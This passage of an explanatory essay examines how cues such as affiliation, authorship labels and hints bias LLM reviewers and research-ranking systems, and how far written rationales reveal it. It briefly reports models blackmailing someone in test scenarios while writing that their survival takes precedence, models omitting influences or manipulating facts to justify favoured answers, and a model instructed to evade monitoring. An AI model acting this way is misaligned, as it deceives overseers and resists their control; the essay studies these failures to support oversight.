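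Errors in detecting acknowledgments may also have inflated the figures. The researchers used a language model as the detector and compared its labels with their own on 100 texts. The published rates correspond to 5 correct detections, 9 false alarms and 11 misses, so the detector wrongly flagged about 11% of the texts that had no acknowledgment. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 16 such texts about 84% of the time. The flat curves show that it cannot have raised false alarms this often for every hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the Filler Tokens and FUR tests on texts that contained no wording from the hint and found similar results, but they did not repeat the faithful@k test this way.

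An auditor who collects sixteen reviews of a paper might find the one that mentions the university, but an editor normally reads only a single review.

### Many small nudges

Zaman and Srivastava also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. They did this by mixing questions and reasoning from runs with and without the hint. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

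direct effect = p(hinted, plain) − p(plain, plain)

indirect effect = p(plain, hinted) − p(plain, plain)

The indirect effect of the professor hint was statistically significant for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. In one example, the hint affected the argument as well as the answer, leading a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles.

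In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced this effect sentence by sentence. They gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model questions that included a professor's hint towards a wrong answer, and found 40 on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. As they added sentences, the share of continuations that reached the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence.

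Any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer might produce a similar rise, so this result alone does not show that the hint shaped the sentences. Better evidence is that the word "Wait", which often appears when a model reconsiders a step, was 30% less common when there was a hint.

In nudged reasoning, as Macar and colleagues call it, the model makes many small choices about which facts to recall, how to present them and whether to reconsider, and a cue slightly changes the odds of each choice. Suppose a review makes five points, each either favourable or unfavourable, and the majority decides the recommendation. If each point is equally likely to go either way, the paper gets a favourable recommendation half the time. If a famous university raises the chance that each point is favourable to 60%, the paper gets one 68% of the time. With fifteen points, that rises to 79%.

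The researchers found signs of the same process in hiring. Qwen3-8B judged identical CVs for an IT job under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified made an interview less likely, as did many sentences mentioning irrelevant skills, such as speaking Spanish. The candidate's name changed how often the model wrote such sentences, which helped explain why its decisions differed between names.

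In peer review, nudging could produce two respectable reviews of the same paper. For example, the battery proposal from earlier might become a paper that tests its method on 30 cells. If the paper carries the famous university's name, the model might call it a "focused study", praise the controlled charging conditions and give it a 7. If it carries the little-known college's name, the model might call it a "weak test" of a method meant for all batteries and give it a 5.

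Both descriptions are accurate, so an editor checking them against the paper would find no error. The name influenced which description the model used and how much weight it gave the sample size. The small sample may have lowered the college's rating, since a test on 300 cells might have earned a 7. But it cannot explain why the university's paper did better, because that paper also had 30 cells. Neither review contains an explanation of the difference, which someone looking for bias would need.

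### How the detector changes the result

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three detectors of acknowledgments to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, in which twelve open-weight models had switched to a hinted answer. A set of 38 search patterns found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them. A pipeline that used the same patterns and then sent the remaining texts to a panel of three language models found them in 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7%. (The results by hint type imply 81.9% for the search patterns, which conflicts with the overall figure. The other two detectors' results are consistent.)

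The choice of detector also changed which models seemed most open. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The detectors disagreed much more on some hints than on others.

| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's opinion, such as a professor's | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
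| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grading system expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Information gained unethically | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Young gives the example of a response that mentions the professor's suggestion, analyses the question and reaches the same answer. The search patterns count this as an acknowledgment because it refers to the professor. Sonnet does not count it, because the response presents its own analysis as the reason for the answer. Young had no human labels for these texts and does not claim that either detector is right.

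This rules out comparing rates from studies that used different detectors. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's detectors gave 94.8% and 74.8% for the same model. The prompts and model versions also differed, so these figures do not show that DeepSeek-R1 came to acknowledge hints more often. For the same reason, the 59% that Chua and Evans reported for reasoning models and the 12.4% in the loan experiment do not show that models acknowledge the influence of hints more often than that of religion.

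Even comparisons within a study can depend on the detector. With the pipeline, models seem most open about other people's opinions, but with Sonnet, other people's opinions rank fourth out of five. Comparisons are safer when the detector and the cue are the same and the gap is large. The finding that Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned a story's date in 200 rationales is also fairly secure, since a stricter detector could not find fewer mentions. A looser one might count praise for a story's modern voice as a mention.

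### Influences a model may be unable to report

A model can quote an affiliation from its input, and QwQ-32B sometimes did. The model may be unable to determine how much the affiliation affected its rating, but it could at least disclose to the editor that it had considered it. The order of two ideas is also visible in the input, but its effect appears only when someone swaps them and repeats the comparison. A judge that sees only one order may therefore never mention order in its reasons because it cannot detect the influence.

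The familiarity of a model's own prose may be even harder for it to report. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' outputs, which is lower when a model is more certain about the next word. Entropy was lower after text the model had written than after other models' text, even when the researchers told every model to write as a pirate or a scientist. A model therefore processes its own writing differently, and this could affect its scores even though it would have no specific passage to cite in its reasons.

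Models may not be able to turn this signal into a correct statement about authorship. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models tried to identify which of them had written a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some models recognised their own text more often than chance, and one in which models picked the text they thought best. Its own experiments suggest that models can sometimes distinguish words they intended to write from words someone inserted into their output, by checking their earlier internal activity. This ability would not obviously help a model recognise its own proposal when judging it in a new conversation.

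More capable models may not be much better at this kind of reporting. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models and did not find that the more capable ones tended to predict their own behaviour in other contexts more accurately.

An omission therefore means different things for different cues. If a review doesn't mention an affiliation that influenced it, the model left out information it could have included. But the model may have had no information about the effect of order or familiar prose, so instructing it to disclose its biases might not help.

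### Why a mention does not prove influence

A model can also cite a reason that had almost no effect on its decision. Macar and colleagues studied test scenarios in which four reasoning models blackmailed someone, often after writing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and regenerated the rest of the reasoning, repeating this until the idea no longer appeared. This hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

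QwQ-32B's approving remark about Carnegie Mellon may have had just as little effect on its rating. Testing this would require counterfactual pairs, in which only the university's name differs. Deleting the remark would not be enough, because the name would still be in the input.

### What an overseer can still use

A model's written reasons can be inadequate for detecting bias. Arcuschin and colleagues note that the gap between what influences a model and the reasons it states undermines oversight, whether or not the omission is deliberate.

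Monitorability is how well a reader can detect important influences or behaviour from a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion to Young's study, cites evidence that models can seem faithful but remain hard to monitor because they omit key factors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring.

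An editor can still use written reasons to catch factual errors, poor arguments and openly stated prejudice. If a review mentions the university, the editor has grounds to run the paper again with the university's name removed. The editor would need the same test to find out whether the university affected a review that doesn't mention it.

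## What the findings mean for systems that rank research directions

Most biases that researchers have measured in language models' judgments of research amount to a few tenths of a point. A shift that small hardly matters in a single review, but a system that ranks research directions usually keeps only the ideas at the top of its list, and small differences in scores can greatly affect which ideas those are.

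### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose a language model scores 1,000 equally good proposals, and a funder pays for the 100 with the highest scores. The scores vary by chance along a bell curve. An irrelevant cue adds 0.2 points to the scores of half the proposals, about as much as the label "your own" added in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

Let s be the standard deviation of the scores within each half, t the score needed for funding (counted from the average score of the other half) and Φ(x) the share of a standard bell curve below x. The chances of funding are then

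favoured: 1 − Φ((t − 0.2) / s)

others: 1 − Φ(t / s)

and t lies where the two chances average 10%. The table gives the results, along with those for a funder who takes only the top 1%.

| Standard deviation | Share funded | Favoured proposals funded | Other proposals funded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 13.4% | 6.6% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 1.7 |
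| 0.5 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 |

With a standard deviation of 1, favoured proposals win 59 of the 100 grants. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they win 67, because 0.2 points is larger relative to the spread of scores. A stricter cut also increases their share. If the system scores the remaining proposals afresh and again keeps a tenth, the bias applies twice, and even with a standard deviation of 1 a favoured proposal is about twice as likely as another to get through both rounds.

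A standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic for noise alone. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review the same ten papers ten times each. Ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The example assumes that all the proposals are equally good and that the cue adds the same amount to every favoured one. Real proposals differ in quality, which widens the spread of scores and makes the bias smaller relative to it. Most of the proposals that gain or lose funding because of the cue will be close to the funding line, so the funder may lose little in average quality even though the competition is unfair.

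A bias that raised every proposal's score by 0.2 points would not change which proposals get funded, because the funding line would rise by the same amount. So if a system ranks only its own ideas and labels all of them as its own, the label may be harmless. The label would matter if the system used a fixed pass mark, or if people's proposals competed in the same pool. It could also matter if it changed some scores more than others, as the AI-use statements did in the experiment by Leysen and colleagues.

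### What is different about ranking directions

A ranking of research directions often has no result to check it against. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) points out that developers therefore choose between idea-generating systems by a model judge's ratings or by how closely the ideas resemble later papers. It also cites Jiang's (2026) finding that ideas judges rated as more novel tended to fare worse in hindsight.

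Machine learning is a partial exception, because many of its experiments are quick to run. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working solutions for past Kaggle competitions. Five models then predicted the score after each change. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted best, with an R² of 0.49 between its predictions and the actual changes in score (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). Kimi K3 predicted worst, with an R² of 0.13. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks highest achieves, on average, a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain over an average idea, which is 70% for Opus and 36% for Kimi.

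Results like these also allow a direct test for self-preference. Bansal and colleagues found that models were on average 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). The prompt contained the task, code, idea and code change but didn't identify the idea's author, so this result applies to ideas without an authorship label. Someone choosing between five-year biology projects has no comparable data for running this test.

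Some published systems use the same model to write, judge and justify ideas, but the harm this does is mostly inferred. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that self-preference is hard to remove from such systems because a model's own text is predictable to it. But the blind tests by Chae and colleagues and by Bansal and colleagues found no self-preference on average. A more plausible worry may be that a model that misses a flaw when writing an idea will miss it again when judging the idea. Using several different models as judges helps, although the survey describes the resulting independence as partial.

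Finally, rejected directions are rarely tried, and the effect of this on oversight has to be inferred. In the example above, the 59 favoured winners and the 41 others would succeed equally often, because all the proposals were equally good. The funder would see no problem in its records, and a ranker trained on those results would have no evidence about the proposals it had turned down. Bansal and colleagues avoided this gap by running every idea, including the half they had asked the models to make harmful. A funder could partly do the same by paying for a few rejected proposals chosen at random, although each would cost as much as any other project.

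### How Co-Scientist ranks its own ideas

Google's Co-Scientist has all three features. Gemini writes and judges the hypotheses, and it uses the tournament's results when writing new ones.

Gottweis and colleagues also use the tournament ratings to measure progress. For each of 203 research goals, they divided the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system produced them. The best rating and the average of the top ten both rose from the earliest group to the latest. Ratings would rise if the hypotheses were improving, but they would also rise if the system were learning to produce what its judge rates highly.

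The paper's debate prompt reduced position bias, but the system uses debates only for top-ranked hypotheses. The order in which hypotheses are presented could therefore still affect the early matches that determine which ones reach the top.

The researchers also blinded the human experts who rated hypotheses from several AI systems on 11 biomedical problems. The experts gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact. These blinded ratings are valuable because a Gemini judge might have favoured Gemini's text in a separate tournament on 15 problems, where Gemini-written hypotheses competed against the experts' own best guesses and the output of OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Blinding the experts protects their ratings but doesn't change the text the ranking agent receives during a match. Laboratory experiments supported some of the system's hypotheses, which is stronger evidence than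 any rating, but only for the hypotheses that someone chose to test.

### Checks that an overseer can run

Someone who runs a system that ranks research directions can test it for bias, or reduce the bias, without access to the model's internals. The tests differ in the resources they need and the biases they can detect.

| Check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide metadata and authorship | Editing each proposal once | Authorship that the model infers from the text |
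| Judge both orders | Twice as many comparisons | Any preference for a feature of the idea itself |
| Normalise style | One rewrite per proposal, plus a check of its content | Differences in framing that survive the rewrite |
| Repeat judgments | One extra judgment per repeat | Any bias that is the same every time |
| Insert counterfactual pairs | Roughly 100 to 600 pairs per cue | Cues that nobody tests |

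Hiding metadata and authorship removes their direct effect on the judgment, so this check needs the least proof. The best evidence for it is the contrast between the two halves of Chae's study, in which the judges showed no self-preference on average when they scored blind but responded strongly to labels. Chae and colleagues leave open whether withholding authorship reliably prevents the bias in other settings. Authorship is also harder to hide when a model revises its own drafts, because the model can tell from the set-up whose work it is reading. Hiding the author's record also discards any legitimate evidence it contains.

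Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for either position on average, but it doesn't recover the information lost to that preference. A judge that always picks the first candidate gives every candidate the same number of wins, so all of them look equally good. In *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023), small open models compared machine-written summaries in both orders and picked the first summary between 13% and 68% of the time, depending on the model, the prompt and which quality they were judging.

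Liusie and colleagues therefore also adjusted the models' probabilities until each position won half the time. This raised accuracy in judging coherence from 61.6% to 66.2% for the more biased of two FlanT5 models, an early open family from Google, but only from 68.6% to 69.8% for the less biased one. These models are obsolete, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge.

Comparing every pair among N ideas in both orders takes N(N − 1) comparisons, which is 240 for 16 ideas and 9,900 for 100. Someone limited to a fixed number of comparisons can instead judge half as many pairs, each in both orders. In a test with the less biased FlanT5 model, this lowered the correlation with human rankings by only about 0.01. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of machine-generated hypotheses, also judges each pair in both orders. It averages the two verdicts and marks the comparison as consistent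 only if they agree, so the overseer can see which verdicts to distrust.

**Normalising style.** There is little evidence for this check. Chae and colleagues had the judges score only the restyled versions of their research proposals, so we don't know whether the rewriting changed the ranking. The label effect persisted, so normalising style does not protect against labels. Training a separate module to flag style for the judge has given mixed results. The rewriter can also lose or add content, and checking for this by hand takes time. *Style over Substance?* compares each rewritten paper with the original by meaning and vocabulary, which takes less time but could miss a single changed number.

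Scoring each proposal several times shows how much of a difference in scores is noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 general questions 50 times each, and 44.7% of the variance was noise. A gap of a few tenths between two proposals may therefore be noise if the model scored each only once.

Averaging repeated ratings reduces noise but leaves the bias. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), a model rated 230 papers from their abstracts. Averaging five ratings instead of using one raised the rank correlation with the study's reference from 0.40 to 0.48. But when the researchers counted every paper rated below 6 as rejected, agreement with the real decisions stayed at about 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the model was consistently too generous. *LLM Judges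 as Raters* (2026) similarly concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate" in essay marking.

In the selection example, averaging can make the outcome less fair. Averaging four independent scores halves the standard deviation of the noise. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the favoured proposals' share of the grants rises from 59% to 67%. Averaging is still useful when proposals differ in quality, because it also helps the better ones, but it should come after a test for bias.

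**Inserting counterfactual pairs.** This is the only check on the list that directly measures the effect of a chosen cue, and most of the evidence on bias in LLM reviewers comes from such pairs. The number needed depends on the noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d points at the usual 5% significance level, an overseer needs about

n = 7.84 × 2σ² / d²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of repeated scores of the same text. For a shift of 0.2 points, this gives 98 pairs with GPT-5.5's noise and about 600 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Reviews of full papers cost an average of 5.8 cents each in the study by Leysen and colleagues, at list prices in October 2026. At that rate the test would cost about $12 to $70 per cue, and proposals are shorter than papers.

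Yes-or-no decisions carry less information than scores, so testing them takes more pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 inputs per cue to test decisions on hiring, loans and admissions. They saved about a third of the cost by stopping a test early when the result was clear or very unlikely to reach significance. They also reduced the risk of overlooking a cue by having a language model read 30 of the inputs and suggest what might influence a decision. An overseer who tests many cues needs stronger evidence for each, because some will appear to matter by chance.

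These studies used fixed collections of inputs. A natural extension is to insert pairs among live proposals, though the benefits are so far inferred. This would test the proposals, prompt and model version in use, and could reveal a bias introduced by a model update. The altered copies should not compete for funding or, in a tournament, affect the ratings of real ideas. A system that remembers earlier proposals might recognise the second copy, so it should judge each copy with no memory of earlier proposals.

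### Why the written reasons are still worth reading

A rationale can omit a cue that influenced the verdict, so a system may be biased even when its rationales show no sign of it. Rationales are still useful because they address individual proposals and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Counterfactual pairs measure a cue's effect across many proposals, so they cannot show what went wrong with a particular one.

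Suppose a model rejects the battery proposal because testing 3,000 cells would be too expensive, but the proposal asks for 30. Anyone who compares the model's reasons with the proposal can catch the mistake before the decision is final. The same comparison can also catch some effects of hidden bias. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work in which models manipulated facts to justify the answer they favoured, and a reader can spot a false statement about a proposal without knowing why the model made it.

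Models' rationales are also worth reading because they can contain openly stated bias, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's remark about Savannah State University. Evaluators can get ideas for counterfactual tests from such remarks with little extra work, because the model has usually written the rationale already.

Reading many rationales together may reveal more than reading them one at a time. If the rationales describe small samples as "focused" in some proposals and "weak" in others, the reader can check whether the two groups of proposals differ in some irrelevant way. Nobody has measured how well this works for research proposals.

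### How human panels compare

A biased ranker may still be better than human panels, which are known to be inconsistent. Beygelzimer and colleagues had two independent committees review the same 882 submissions to NeurIPS 2021 (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, compared with the 35.1% expected if they had accepted the same number at random. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the experiment, in 2014, found disagreement on 25.9% of papers.

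The analysis of the 2021 data also suggests that decisions would become more arbitrary if the conference were more selective. Funders often accept a smaller share of submissions than conferences do, and their reviewers have no results to read. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) summarises studies in which two reviewers' scores for the same grant proposal correlated weakly to moderately, substantially less than is typical in journal peer review. Low agreement between a model and one expert is therefore weak evidence that the model judges proposals poorly.

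People are biased as well as inconsistent. Reviewers were far more willing to reject a finance paper when they saw the name of its little-known author than when they saw the name of his Nobel laureate co-author. Leysen and colleagues cite evidence that people trust others less when they disclose using AI, although machine-learning experts in one study rated paper abstracts higher when told which were machine-written. No study has given a grant panel and a current model the same proposals with the same cues changed, so nobody can say which is more biased.

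Models seem to be more consistent than human reviewers. *APRES* (2026) ran committees of LLM reviewers in a design modelled on the NeurIPS experiments, and they agreed more often than the human committees had. But a model can be consistent by treating every paper alike. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for LLM reviewers, found that human reviews differed between papers that were later accepted and those that were rejected, while model reviews were much the same for both. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged papers' contributions more repeatably than human annotators did, but warns that a model can repeat the same bias on every run.

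Consistency also makes a bias harder to escape. A good proposal that loses by bad luck can win with the next panel, and different panels' prejudices partly cancel out. If several funders used the same model, a proposal with an unfavoured cue would face the same disadvantage each time. This is an inference from how the selection example works over repeated rounds.

Leysen and colleagues would give AI reviewers the tedious work of checking claims, reproducing results and finding faulty references, and leave judgments of interest, novelty and importance to people. This would keep models from scoring novelty, the score that the "your own" label raised most for research proposals. But human experts often disagree about novelty and importance, so a human panel would need some of the same checks, starting with hidden names and a second panel for a sample of the proposals.
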